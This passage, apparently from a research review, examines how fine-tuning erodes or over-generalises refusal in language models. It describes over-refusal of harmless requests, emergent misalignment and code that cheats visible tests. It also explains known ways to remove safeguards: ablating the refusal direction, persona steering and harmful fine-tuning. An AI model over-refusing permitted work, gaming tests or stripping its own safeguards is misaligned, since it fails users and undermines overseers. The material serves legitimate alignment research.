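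Suppose a model refuses 90% of harmful requests and 5% of harmless look-alikes. Training that adds 2 to $b$ raises these rates to 98.5% and 28%. Subtracting 2 instead lowers them to 55% and under 1%. Refusal changes a lot in both cases, but the model is no better or worse at telling the two kinds of request apart.

There is some evidence that fine-tuning often works like a change in $b$. In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) studied fine-tuned models that act on conclusions their training data only implied. In many cases, LoRA had essentially added one constant vector to the model's activations, whatever the input, and training only such a vector produced the same generalisation. A constant vector could even produce a *backdoor*, a behaviour that should appear only after a trigger. Since the vector is the same with or without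 the trigger, the rest of the model must make the behaviour conditional, presumably by responding differently to the vector when the trigger is present.

Experiments with very small networks also suggest that reusing what a network has learned is faster than rebuilding it. In *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026), researchers trained networks on addition that wraps around like the hours on a clock, then fine-tuned them on other operations. When the new operation needed the same internal features and only a different mapping from them to answers, the networks learned it 2.3 to 6.6 times faster than from scratch. Subtraction needs the same features in a different combination, and networks that had spread the addition over many neurons took 1,540 passes through the data to learn it, slightly more than the 1,410 needed from scratch.

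The hypothesis would be weakened if a model quickly learned to refuse a category of request that no probe could detect in its activations beforehand. It would also be weakened if a model had good training data but failed to learn a condition that a probe could easily detect. The model trained on the invented religion of Gramenism comes closest to the first case, because its grounds for refusing were new. However, the religion's rules combined familiar ideas such as grass and farming, and nobody probed the model before training.

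Fine-tuning can learn new features, at least in simple networks, so the strong version of the hypothesis, that it can't learn any, is false for those networks. *Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (2026) proves that fine-tuning can add a feature missing from pretraining while keeping the old ones. The number of examples needed grows in proportion to the size of the input, regardless of how many features the network already has. *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning* (Anguita, Locatello and colleagues, 2026) shows that the scale of a network's starting weights affects whether it can refine old features as well as reuse them. The defensible version of the hypothesis is therefore about how much data and training fine-tuning needs to learn a new condition.

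### The refusal direction

Much of the research on how models represent refusal starts from Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. At each layer, a language model holds a vector of several thousand numbers for every token. The researchers ran harmful and harmless requests through a model, averaged the vectors for each group, and subtracted one average from the other:

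$$\mathbf{r}_{i,l} = \frac{1}{|D_{\text{harmful}}|}\sum_{t\in D_{\text{harmful}}}\mathbf{x}_{i,l}(t)\;-\;\frac{1}{|D_{\text{harmless}}|}\sum_{t\in D_{\text{harmless}}}\mathbf{x}_{i,l}(t)$$

The vector $\mathbf{x}_{i,l}(t)$ is the activation at token position $i$ and layer $l$ for request $t$. This gives one candidate direction for each layer and position. The researchers tested the candidates on further requests and kept the one whose deletion reduced refusal most.

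To delete the direction, they removed the part of every activation that pointed along it, at all layers and positions. To add it, they increased the activations along it at a single layer:

$$\text{delete: } \mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{r}}\,(\hat{\mathbf{r}}^{\top}\mathbf{x}) \qquad\qquad \text{add: } \mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} + \alpha\,\mathbf{r}$$

Here $\hat{\mathbf{r}}$ is $\mathbf{r}$ scaled to length 1, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the push. In 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters, deleting the direction suppressed refusal of harmful requests, and adding it made the models refuse harmless ones. A small permanent edit to the weights has the same effect as deleting the direction, and free software now automates this edit.

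The result made it seem that a single direction controls refusal, which would explain why refusal is so easy to weaken. Arditi and colleagues also found the direction in base models and proposed that safety training repurposes it, as the hypothesis would predict.

*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* disputes this for OLMo 3, whose developers released checkpoints from throughout its training. The direction that separated refused from answered requests in the base model had a cosine similarity of only 0.155 with the refusal direction in the finished chat model. That is about twice what chance would produce, so the base model had a weak precursor. Noise can't explain the low similarity, because directions computed from separate halves of the data were almost identical. The similarity did not grow over the last 13 pretraining checkpoints tested.

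The model's representation of moral content, by contrast, reached a cosine similarity of 0.999 with its final pretraining form before any safety training began. Supervised fine-tuning then rotated it by about 40 degrees, and preference training and RL left it there. In terms of the formula, post-training seems to have built most of the link between harm and refusal in OLMo 3, while the information about harm came from pretraining. This counts against the idea that fine-tuning only adjusts mechanisms the model already has, though fine-tuning could still rely on existing conditions.

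### One direction across languages

If refusal depends on one direction, a direction computed from English requests should also control refusal in other languages. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* by translating harmful and harmless requests from English into 13 other languages. Deleting the English direction greatly increased compliance with harmful requests in every language. Deleting directions computed from German, Chinese or Thai requests also raised compliance to around 90% or more in the languages where the models had previously refused.

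The models already refused harmful requests more reliably in some of the 14 languages than in others. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct complied with 1.9% of the harmful requests in English, 29.2% in Korean and 82.9% in Yoruba. The refusal directions for different languages were nearly parallel, but the models separated harmful from harmless requests less clearly outside English. The models seem to use the same refusal mechanism across languages, but it receives a weaker signal of harmfulness in some of them.

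This might help explain why harmless fine-tuning reduced refusal in Korean but barely in English in the experiment by Nikkumbh and colleagues. If the harm signal is weaker in Korean, more requests are close to the point where the model stops refusing, so the same drop in $b$ makes it answer more of them. They used a different model and did not measure its activations, so this is a guess.

### More than one kind of refusal

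In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed a separate direction for each of 11 categories of refusal, including hate speech, help with crime, incomplete questions and harmless requests that were wrongly refused. In Gemma-2-9B, the cosine between two of these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs were close to perpendicular. Directions for safety refusals were more similar to each other than to directions for incomplete or impossible requests.

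Adding any of the directions had much the same effect on how often the model refused. At higher strengths, the model refused more of both the harmful and the harmless requests, until it refused nearly everything. The directions differed mainly in the style of refusal they produced, such as citing a policy or asking for more context.

Removing directions revealed more of a difference. Without the safety direction, the model made almost no safety refusals but still declined about 30–50% of requests that were incomplete, ambiguous or beyond its abilities. Removing a direction computed from all 11 categories suppressed every kind of refusal. To see why, the researchers used sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into many simpler features. They found a core set of features shared by many kinds of refusal, and others tied to a particular subject or style.

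Son and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by comparing more closely matched questions. They wrote 213 sets of four questions, each set on a single topic such as finding a phone number. One question was unanswerable, one was harmful, and two were acceptable versions of these. The directions for the two kinds of refusal had a cosine similarity of 0.70 to 0.79 at the layer where they were most similar. A probe trained to detect harmful requests also detected unanswerable ones with 80–86% accuracy, while a probe trained on unanswerable questions detected harmful requests only 58–63% of the time.

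The large common component may explain why teaching a model to admit ignorance can also make it refuse safe requests, as happened with the Llama and Qwen models. Training that pushes activations along this component affects both kinds of refusal. Over-refusal did not rise in Gemma, though its directions overlapped almost as much, so overlap alone does not reliably predict over-refusal.

*Minionese* (2026), a study of multilingual safety, describes research by Wollschläger and colleagues that found families of directions able to control refusal, forming a cone with several dimensions. The 2024 result still shows that one direction is enough to raise or lower refusal, but it is less convincing as a description of the process that leads a model to refuse.

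### Recognising harm and declining

The way researchers compute the refusal direction leaves its meaning ambiguous. A chat model refuses most harmful requests and answers most harmless ones, so the difference between its representations of the two groups could reflect harm, the decision to refuse, or both.

In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao and colleagues (2025) examined harmful requests that a model answered and harmless ones that it refused. At the last token of the request, activations grouped mainly by whether the request was harmful. At the last token of the chat template, just before the reply, they grouped by whether the model was about to refuse, so answered harmful requests looked like answered harmless ones. Removing the template tokens after the request made models refuse much less, which suggests that models compute refusal partly at those tokens.

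Adding either a harmfulness direction or a refusal direction can make a model refuse a harmless request, so the researchers needed a test in which the two would have opposite effects. After each request, they added a question about whether it could cause harm, and the model had to answer "Certainly" or "No". The model normally answered "No" for harmless requests. Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No". Making refusal words more likely could not have produced "Certainly", so the harmfulness direction must affect something else.

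A reader commenting on *llms encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, the researchers' summary of their work, objected that answering "No" is not the same as declining to answer, and that a direction that produces "No" here might just make negative words more likely. The researchers accepted that this could be true, and that it is unclear whether models represent declining as a general idea or only learn to produce certain words.

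*Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) locates recognising harm and refusing in different layers of a multilingual model. Harmful and harmless requests were easiest to tell apart around layer 9, while the change that accompanied refusal was small there and grew until layer 18. The harm and refusal directions were nearly perpendicular at every layer, with a cosine of at most 0.10. When the researchers added the harm direction at layer 10, its effect on refusal words disappeared before the output. The growth of the refusal change is weak evidence that the two steps are separate, because activations tend to grow through a network anyway, but the angle between the directions is better evidence.

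If recognition and refusal are separate, fine-tuning can weaken the connection between them without changing recognition. In the formula, $w$ or $b$ falls while $h$ stays the same. Zhao and colleagues found that training a model to accept harmful requests had little effect on how it represented harm internally. The probes that still worked after harmless fine-tuning are also evidence that recognition can survive fine-tuning.

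The separation may also explain why erosion spreads across subjects. Zhao and colleagues found that harmfulness directions varied more between categories of harm than refusal directions did. Training a model to answer harmful requests in one category could therefore weaken refusal in all of them. They suggest this as a possible cause of emergent misalignment but did not test it.

One response is to fine-tune the model to couple its harmfulness and refusal directions. *HARC* (2026) does this both in the prompt and during the reply, and reports better safety without a loss of general ability. Coupling can only help where the model detects the harm, so it would do little for Yoruba if the harm signal is too weak there. It could also increase over-refusal where the model misclassifies harmless requests as harmful.

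It is also unclear how much of its moral understanding a model uses when it refuses. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* reports that in OLMo 3, about three-quarters of the input affecting refusal came from outside the representation of moral content, and the part inside it was mostly a single harm signal. Deleting the refusal direction stopped the model refusing but barely lowered its score on moral judgements, from 0.75 to 0.73. The test of what refusal uses included only 42 pairs of requests in one model, and Llama's refusal used moral content more broadly.

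### A compliant persona inside the model

Even a model that recognises harm and starts to form a refusal may not express it. Zhong and Li (2026), in *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, tested whether the model's persona can block refusal at this last stage. They compared activations under prompts describing a compliant assistant with activations under prompts describing the opposite, and used the difference as a compliant-persona direction. They then added it at layer 20 of two chat models and gave each model 313 harmful requests:

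| Change to the activations | Llama: refused | Llama: incoherent | Qwen: refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.4% | 1.6% | 69.0% |
| Compliant persona added at layer 20 | 1.6% | 56.2% | 31.9% |
| Added, then persona component removed at layer 20 | 96.8% | 1.6% | 67.1% |
| Added, then persona component removed at layer 22 | 85.9% | 3.8% | 75.7% |
| Added, then persona component removed at layer 24 | 49.8% | 31.3% | 38.3% |
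| Added, then a random direction removed at layer 22 | 1.6% | 54.0% | 32.3% |

Llama's refusal rate fell from 97.4% to 1.6%, but only 42.2% of its replies complied, and over half were incoherent. Qwen's refusal rate started much lower and fell by about half.

The recovery to 96.8% is also weaker evidence than it looks. Zhong and Li added the persona direction at layer 20, then immediately removed the same component at that layer. This largely undoes the intervention, so refusal was almost bound to return. The results at layer 22 are more informative. Refusal mostly came back when they removed the persona component there, two layers after adding it, while removing a random direction did nothing. Removing the persona component at layer 24 worked only partly, so some of its effect had already passed into the rest of the computation.

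Only a small part of the push from adding the persona went directly against the refusal direction, because the two had a cosine of −0.18 in Llama and −0.28 in Qwen. Adding the refusal direction back at layers 22 and 24 restored Llama's refusal to 65.5%, whereas adding it at layer 14 left refusal at 2.6%. Zhong and Li conclude that the persona affects whether a model expresses refusal rather than whether it forms the refusal signal. They also note that the addition at layer 14 may cause a separate fault. The replies it produced usually counted as bypassing refusal but contained almost no harmful information.

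The experiment shows that a change in persona can suppress refusal inside a model, so it is plausible that fine-tuning sometimes erodes refusal by changing the character. But the experiment did not train either model, and it does not show that instruction data such as Alpaca works this way. Models fine-tuned on such data usually stay fairly fluent, unlike the steered Llama. The compliant persona also makes it hard to separate character from refusal, because compliance is by definition close to the opposite of refusal. A kind or curious persona would have been a stronger test.

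A researcher could test the link to training by fine-tuning a model on harmless instructions, measuring whether its activations move along the persona direction, and then removing that movement. If this restored refusal, and removing an equally large movement in another direction did not, the persona would be a likely cause. If refusal did not return, fine-tuning would more likely have damaged the connection between harm and refusal.

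### Shared circuits in a toy model

The experiments on directions explain how a model can refuse less while still recognising harmful requests, but they explain less about why new refusals spread to harmless ones. Refusal could also spread from one copying task to the other in the toy models of Bruijns and colleagues, which are small enough to examine in detail.

Each input gave four solved examples before the string the model had to answer. Throughout the balanced curriculum, half of the training inputs called for the first symbol of a string and half for the last. In the imbalanced curriculum, 90% of the inputs initially called for the last symbol, and that share fell steadily to 50%.

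All 100 models trained on the imbalanced curriculum learned to solve new examples of both tasks. Only 22 of the 100 balanced models did, and the rest mostly memorised their training data. The researchers compared refusal only among the successful models, so the difference in over-refusal does not come from some models having failed to learn the tasks.

In the balanced models, refusal spread to the other task, especially early in fine-tuning, even though examples of answering that task made up 10% of the data. This happened whichever task the models had to refuse.

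To trace the circuits, the researchers copied the activations of individual parts of a model from one run into another and checked which parts changed the answer. The balanced models relied on attention for both tasks, while the imbalanced ones solved one of them mainly with the feed-forward network, the part of a layer that processes each token separately. After refusal training, the components that had mattered most for solving the tasks also produced the refusals. Fine-tuning reused the existing circuit instead of adding a separate check at the end, so in the balanced models a change made for one task also affected the other.

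Over-refusal correlated with overlapping circuits across many training settings, and this held even in the rare cases where a balanced curriculum produced separate circuits. The imbalanced models also represented the current task in a form that a simple probe could read, while the balanced models did not do so strongly. Both kinds of model could use the distinction between tasks to solve them, but refusal training was selective only where that distinction was easy to read. These results support the hypothesis well, although the networks had only two or four layers.

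A second experiment used invented profiles of people, with rules such as "anyone named Bob is a builder". During pretraining, the share of rule-breaking sentences either stayed at 40% or rose from 5% to 80%. Fine-tuning on correct sentences then brought rule-breaking close to zero in ordinary text generated by both groups of models. But when the researchers prompted the models with the conditions that triggered the rules, the models trained with a constant share broke them more often. A developer who sampled only ordinary output could miss this.

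Bruijns and colleagues say that over-refusal in real language models mostly occurs where harmful and harmless requests are hard to distinguish, and that shared circuits may make it worse. Both explanations are plausible, and they call for different remedies. Better training examples of harmful and harmless requests that look alike would help a model that can't tell them apart. A model whose circuits overlap might need different pretraining, but nobody has shown that the order of pretraining data has this effect at the scale of a chat model.

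### The first few words of a reply

An older explanation is that safety training is shallow and acts mostly on the opening tokens of a reply. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues support this partly with results from base models. Llama-2-7B gave harmful answers to 68.6% of test requests, but only 2.1% when the researchers started its reply with "I apologize, but I cannot". For Gemma-7B, the rate fell from 85.4% to 1.0%. Both models had already learned to continue a refusal, so safety training could prevent many harmful answers just by making them start one.

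The researchers also measured how differently the base and chat models predicted each token of harmful answers. The difference was largest over the first few tokens and much smaller afterwards. This follows from the training. People who write example replies rarely begin with harmful instructions and then refuse, so supervised fine-tuning does not teach a model to recover from a harmful opening. In RL, a model that always opens with a refusal almost never produces a harmful opening, so it gets no penalty for what it would do after one. Stock refusal openings make it even easier for training to change only the first few tokens.

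Shallow safety training would make refusal easy to remove. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples, its share of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two training steps and 87.9% after six. The model's predictions changed most at the start of the reply. The researchers could make safety more durable by limiting how much fine-tuning changed the predictions for those early tokens, or by training on replies that begin harmfully and then turn into refusals.

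Later work supports the idea that how far safety training reaches into a reply depends on the training method. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compared ordinary DPO with a version that introduces the training data in stages. Staged training suppressed harmful text about three times as strongly in total. Between tokens 20 and 100, average suppression was 9.0 with staged training and 3.3 with ordinary DPO. The staged models also resisted attempts to start their reply with harmful text. Ordinary DPO still had some effect between tokens 20 and 100, so "a few tokens deep" exaggerates how shallow its effect is.

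The main criticism is that shallow changes to a model's output do not imply that it represents harm shallowly. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) interrupted harmful replies by inserting the tokens that normally open an assistant's turn, and read the model's activations at those tokens. The further the harmful reply had gone, the more clearly those activations marked it as harmful. The signal was much weaker at the reply's own words. So as a model continues a harmful answer, its activations may contain more and more evidence that it should stop, without that evidence affecting the next word.

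The account also does not predict which harmless data will erode refusal. Fine-tuning on medical exam questions gives a model new ways to begin a reply, just as fine-tuning on general instructions does, yet it left refusal almost intact in the experiments by Cao and colleagues, so changing the opening words can't be enough to erode refusal. It probably matters whether the new openings also become more likely after a harmful request, which depends on how similar the model's internal state is after that request to its state after the training prompts.

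## Looking for the cause in the training process

Fine-tuning can preserve or remove refusal in the same chat model, depending on the training data. An explanation therefore also has to cover how strongly each example affects a behaviour and which of several possible solutions training reaches.

### How hard each method pushes

Suppose a model refuses a request with probability $p$, and a score $z$ determines that probability:

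$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

SFT on refusals raises $\ln p$. In RL with a reward of 1 for refusing and 0 for anything else, training raises the average reward, which is $p$ itself. The push on $z$ is the slope in each case:

$$\text{SFT: } \frac{d \ln p}{dz} = 1-p \qquad\qquad \text{RL: } \frac{dp}{dz} = p(1-p)$$

The RL push is smaller by a factor of $p$, the share of attempts in which the model refuses, because RL can only reinforce refusals that the model produces. SFT on compliant answers gives a push of $-p$, away from refusal.

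| Refusal probability | SFT on refusals | RL rewarding refusals | SFT on compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.999 | 0.000999 | −0.001 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.5 |
| 0.97 | 0.03 | 0.029 | −0.97 |

When a model almost never shows a behaviour, SFT pushes it towards that behaviour 1,000 times as hard as RL does. When the model already shows the behaviour 97% of the time, the two methods push nearly equally, and both push weakly because training on what the model already does changes it little.

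If $z$ moves at a rate equal to the push, raising refusal from 0.1% to 50% takes 7.9 units of training with SFT and 1,013 with RL. Going from 50% to 97% takes 35 units with SFT and 39 with RL. SFT on compliant answers then brings the rate back down to 50% in 4.4 units, about an eighth of the training SFT needed to raise it from 50% to 97%.

This fits how quickly 100 harmful examples broke refusal in Llama-2-7B-Chat. It would hold equally for any other behaviour that a model shows 97% of the time, so it isn't specific to refusal.

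The formula also helps explain why Fraser and colleagues saw less erosion when a model trained on its own answers. If a behaviour appears in a fraction $p$ of those answers, the average push is $p(1-p) - (1-p)p = 0$. Repeated passes over the same sample can still change the model, as happened in their experiment.

A model with one variable leaves out a lot. A refusal has many tokens and many possible wordings, and SFT adjusts the probability of each token separately. Common optimisers enlarge small gradients, and many RL methods rescale rewards so that rare successes count for more. The figures are therefore a better guide to the relative strength of the training signal than to training time.

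The one-variable model's most serious limitation is that it treats each request separately, as Cho and colleagues' formula for RL does. The one-variable model therefore cannot predict which harmless data will erode refusal, or how training on articles about an assistant that refuses requests could change a language model's replies.

### When reinforcement learning has nothing to reinforce

If a model refuses a request once in 1,000 attempts and RL samples 16 responses, the chance that at least one is a refusal is 1.6%. Without a refusal, every reward is zero, so training has nothing to strengthen. Developers can avoid this by first using SFT to make refusals more common.

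*Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) describes a similar problem in reasoning tasks. RL that rewarded only correct final answers failed when the training data had no simple examples. When simple examples were included, the model did well even on problems harder than any in the training data. The simple problems presumably gave the model early successes to build on. The study did not cover refusal.

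RL may also be limited to choosing among behaviours the model already has. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) considers an idealised model that combines several fixed ways of responding:

$$\pi_w(y \mid x) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\,\pi_i(y \mid x)$$

Each $\pi_i$ is a policy, a rule for responding to any prompt $x$, and $w_i$ is its weight. In this picture, RL raises the weights of policies that get high rewards without changing the policies themselves.

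Suppose a model is a mixture of two policies, one that refuses every request and one that answers every request, and RL can change only the weight on each. RL can then change the refusal rate, but the rate is always the same for harmful and harmless requests. Selective refusal needs a policy that already distinguishes between them. This is an extreme case, because real RL also changes the policies themselves. RL that rewarded harmful answers in one unusual format worked within 60 steps, which suggests that the model already gave such answers occasionally.

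### Inoculation prompting

If a model learns little from training on responses it already tends to produce, then asking for a behaviour during training should reduce how much of that behaviour it learns. Two groups tested this in October 2025 with inoculation prompting. They added an instruction to the training examples that asked for an unwanted trait, then removed the instruction for testing.

In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on maths answers written in Spanish, all in capital letters. The model normally learned both habits and kept them on unrelated questions. When the training examples began with "You always speak in Spanish", the trained model almost always answered in English at test time but still often used capitals.

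The instruction might raise the probability of Spanish from 0.001 to 0.97 before any training. By the formula, the push towards Spanish would then fall from 0.999 to 0.03, while the push towards capitals would stay the same. Tan and colleagues give a similar explanation: the instruction makes the data less surprising, which reduces the pressure to change the model's behaviour in all contexts.

They tested the idea more directly by first teaching a small Qwen model that a character called Bob speaks Spanish and one called Alice writes in capitals. "You are Bob" then worked about as well as an explicit instruction to speak Spanish, while "You are Alice" had a weaker effect than an explicit request for capitals. The model would not have associated the names with these behaviours before the first round of training, so at least part of the effect comes from what a prompt leads the model to predict.

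The same approach limited emergent misalignment. Telling a model during training on insecure code that it was a malicious, evil assistant greatly reduced its broad misalignment afterwards. *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* reports that misalignment fell from about 7% to 0.2–0.3% in three models with 6.9 billion parameters, a larger drop than with placebo prompts.

In a separate paper with the same main title, *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) tested whether prompts that draw out a trait more strongly also protect against it better. As the formula predicts, they found correlations of 0.57 to 0.90 in four settings, including sycophancy and toxic replies.

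Their experiment with a Qwen base model fits this explanation less well. They trained it on programs that cheated by passing only the visible test. None of their prompts made the original model cheat, so the push towards cheating should have stayed the same. Training with the prompts still reduced cheating. Prompts about unrelated matters reduced it much less, so the content of the prompts mattered.

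Riché and Warncke (2026) propose a rival explanation in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, that a model can learn to show a trait only when the training prompt is present, whatever that prompt says. They repeated seven earlier set-ups and found that in several, irrelevant prompts, such as a fact about Venus, also suppressed some traits. When they replaced the fixed instruction with thousands of rewordings, the wanted trait often returned, but the unwanted one usually did too.

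They still think that when the method succeeds, it is mostly because of genuine inoculation. In their view, the model quickly learns to link the prompt with the unwanted trait, and training then pushes it less towards learning the trait in general. That would explain the result with the Qwen base model, because a push that starts strong can weaken early in training. Each point in their graphs comes from a single training run, so it is uncertain how much each of the two effects contributes.

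*Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* reports that models trained with inoculation prompting rarely corrected a user's false claim. Inoculation removes a push towards agreeing, but the model still needs other training to learn the right answer.

### Traits that a model refuses to show

A model that refuses to write hate speech will usually refuse even when a training prompt asks for it. The probability of hate speech stays near zero with the prompt, so the formula predicts that inoculation will fail and the model will learn hate speech from the data as strongly as it would without the prompt.

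In *Inoculation Adapters*, Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026) tested a way around this. They first trained a removable LoRA adapter to produce the unwanted trait, then froze it and trained a second adapter on data containing both the unwanted trait and a wanted one. The combined model therefore showed the unwanted trait from the start of the second adapter's training. For testing, they kept only the second adapter.

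In one experiment, a small Qwen chat model was trained on replies that contained hate speech and used capital letters. Prompting did not stop the model from learning hate speech, but the adapter method suppressed it. The adapter method also worked for a cipher the model did not already know, and partly worked for sycophancy in a base model that followed instructions unreliably.

Two checks support the explanation. Training loss started lower with the adapter than without it in most of the nine set-ups, so the data was less surprising. A frozen adapter with random weights of the same size did no better than ordinary training. But an adapter trained on an unrelated trait helped somewhat, which suggests that some of the learning still depended on the adapter being attached.

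The simplest adapter reduced the wanted trait more than prompting did, and the averages across set-ups have wide margins of error. The result on hate speech is still good evidence for the formula, because the formula predicts that prompting will fail in this case and adapters will succeed.

Inoculation might weaken attempts to install refusal, though none of these studies tested this. If a developer puts "refuse all harmful requests" in the system prompt of every training example, the model may learn to refuse well with that prompt and much less without it. Varying the prompts and leaving the instruction out of many examples would be a sensible precaution.

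### Elasticity

The size of a fine-tuning update depends on the model's current behaviour. *Language Models Resist Alignment* argues that the model's training history matters too. It attributes elasticity, the tendency to return to pretraining behaviour, to pretraining using far more data than fine-tuning.

In this argument, a language model is a way to compress text. A token that the model gives a probability of 1/2 takes one bit to store, and a token with a probability of 1/4 takes two. Better predictions therefore produce smaller files, and reducing the training loss is the same as improving compression.

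A model with limited capacity cannot compress everything equally well. If it has to compress a huge dataset and a small one together, it saves the most space overall by favouring the huge one. Let $D_1$ be the pretraining data, $D_2$ the alignment data and $D_3$ a small amount of new data. The main theorem is

$$\frac{d\gamma_2}{dl} = \Theta\!\left(k\,\frac{d\gamma_1}{dl}\right), \qquad l = \frac{|D_3|}{|D_2|}, \quad k = \frac{|D_1|}{|D_2|}$$

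Here $\gamma_i$ measures how poorly the model compresses dataset $i$, and $\Theta$ means "up to a constant factor". As new data arrives, the fit to the alignment data worsens about $k$ times as fast as the fit to the pretraining data. The models in *Alignment Pretraining* were trained on 550 billion tokens before post-training and about 4 billion during SFT, so $k$ is roughly 140.

One experiment tested whether it is easier to train a model back toward an earlier state than forward to a later one. The researchers fine-tuned three Llama base models on each of three datasets and saved copies after each third of training. They then trained earlier copies on later copies' responses, and vice versa. Training backward gave a lower training loss in all 27 comparisons, though the gap was sometimes tiny (0.1719 against 0.1721 in one case).

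A lower loss can result from more predictable responses as well as from less resistance, because the lowest possible loss depends on how predictable the responses are. The two directions used different responses, so if earlier copies wrote more predictable text, moving back would look easier even if the models had no tendency to return.

In another experiment, Llama-2-7B and Gemma-2B were trained on 1,000 to 10,000 safe conversations and then on 100 to 2,000 unsafe ones. Models trained on more safe conversations started out safer, but their safety fell faster and ended lower. The drop was also steeper in larger Qwen models and in versions of TinyLlama with more pretraining.

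The formula for SFT explains why the safer models' scores fell faster, because unsafe examples produce larger updates in a safer model. It does not explain why those models ended up less safe than the others, since a model that starts with a higher score should still score higher after the same training. This crossover is the best evidence that something besides the size of the updates affected the result. But the experiment measured safety scores, not how close each model came to its original state, so it does not establish that the models were returning to pretraining behaviour.

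A larger problem is that the theorem describes a model trained on all three datasets together. In practice, a developer fine-tunes on the new data alone, so the loss doesn't reward the model for continuing to compress its pretraining text. The main theoretical limitation named in the paper is its assumption about how the data is distributed.

Evidence from pretraining experiments is also mixed. Pretraining on documents about well-behaved AI has a lasting benefit, which fits elasticity. However, *Alignment Pretraining* also reports that the model pretrained on documents about badly behaved AI was *less* misaligned after post-training than the model pretrained on ordinary text. If the models had simply returned to their pretraining behaviour, it would have been more misaligned.

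Elasticity predicts that safety behaviours will be hard to install and easy to erode, but only in general terms. It implies that any behaviour absent from pretraining should be hard to install, even a favourite animal, and it doesn't easily explain why a few hundred examples were enough to make base models refuse. It also depends on the amount of new data, not its content, so it gives no reason to expect general instructions to erode refusal more than maths problems do.

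### Why broad misalignment is easier to learn

Different learned behaviours can also fit the same training data. For example, a model trained on bad medical advice could learn to give bad advice only about medicine, or it could learn to be harmful in general.

*narrow misalignment is hard emergent misalignment is easy*, a research update, compares misalignment confined to one subject with misalignment that spreads to others. After training on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice, a chat model gave bad answers to about 60% of medical questions and misaligned answers to about 40% of general ones. Adding good advice on other subjects did not work well as a way to confine the misalignment to medicine. It still spread when one-sixth of the data was bad. When the researchers diluted the bad advice enough to stop the spread, the model gave bad medical advice less than 5% of the time.

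The researchers therefore forced a narrow solution by adding a penalty to the loss:

$$L = L_{\text{SFT}}(\text{medical}) + \lambda\,D_{\text{KL}}(\text{other subjects})$$

The KL divergence, $D_{\text{KL}}$, measures how far the new model's predictions have moved from the original chat model's. The researchers calculated it on both good and bad advice about other subjects. With a large enough $\lambda$, the model gave bad medical advice up to 65% of the time and no misaligned answers to the general test questions. With a smaller $\lambda$, it could also look harmless on those questions, but scaling up the trained weights revealed broad misalignment.

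They then compared the two solutions in three forms: a single vector added to the activations, a rank-1 LoRA and a rank-32 LoRA. To test *efficiency*, they multiplied the trained weights by different factors and measured the loss on the medical data at each size. The general solution reached a lower loss, usually with smaller weights.

For *stability*, they added noise to the trained weights:

$$x' = \sqrt{1-\varepsilon^2}\,x + \varepsilon y$$

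Here $x$ represents the trained weights, $y$ is noise at right angles to them, and $\varepsilon$ sets the amount of noise. The loss rose more for the narrow solution at every noise level. When the researchers removed the KL penalty and continued training, the narrow models became generally misaligned.

The general solution fits the medical data better, which is surprising because a narrow model could in principle give identical medical answers. In the discussion under the post, one of the researchers suggested that a narrow model must first detect that a question is medical, and that even rare failures to do so add a lot to the loss. Suppose a narrow model gives the training answer a probability of 0.9 in 95% of cases and 0.001 in the rest, while a general model always gives it 0.8. The narrow model has the higher average probability, but its average loss is 0.45, compared with 0.22 for the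 general model. A reader objected that models recognise medical questions easily, and the researchers had not yet tested the explanation.

Another possible reason is that a single change can help on every training example. *The Illusion of Expertise* (2026), a study of models that process images and text, argues that when all the training answers come from one narrow subject, a constant shift towards that subject's words lowers the loss on all examples at once. Gradient descent therefore keeps increasing the shift.

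In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen model on risky financial advice with several learning-rate schedules. They found no run that fit the training data equally well but was clearly less misaligned in general. This supports the idea that ordinary training rarely finds the narrow solution, though they tested only one model and one dataset.

The misalignment may spread less widely than "general" suggests. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) measured how close 822 test prompts were to the training prompts in the original model's activations. The closer a prompt was, the more harmful the trained model's answer tended to be, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness across 12 combinations of model and data. Rewriting training data from advice into code, or the reverse, cut misalignment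 by 52.5% on average, even though the content stayed the same.

Li and colleagues also found that different datasets can lead to different internal changes. In an Olmo model, the misalignment directions from medical and financial advice were similar, with a cosine similarity of 0.77, but those from medical advice and insecure code were almost unrelated, at −0.04. Removing the insecure-code direction from the model trained on medical advice made it more misaligned.

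Surface features can mislead researchers about how lasting these changes are. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that a few good examples seemed to reverse misalignment almost immediately, but largely because the good and bad examples differed in length. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes why misalignment spreads so broadly as an open question.

### Extending the argument to selective refusal

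Refusing everything is a broader solution than refusing only harmful requests, so over-refusal could have the same cause as broad misalignment. No study here measured how efficient or stable selective refusal is, so what follows is inference.

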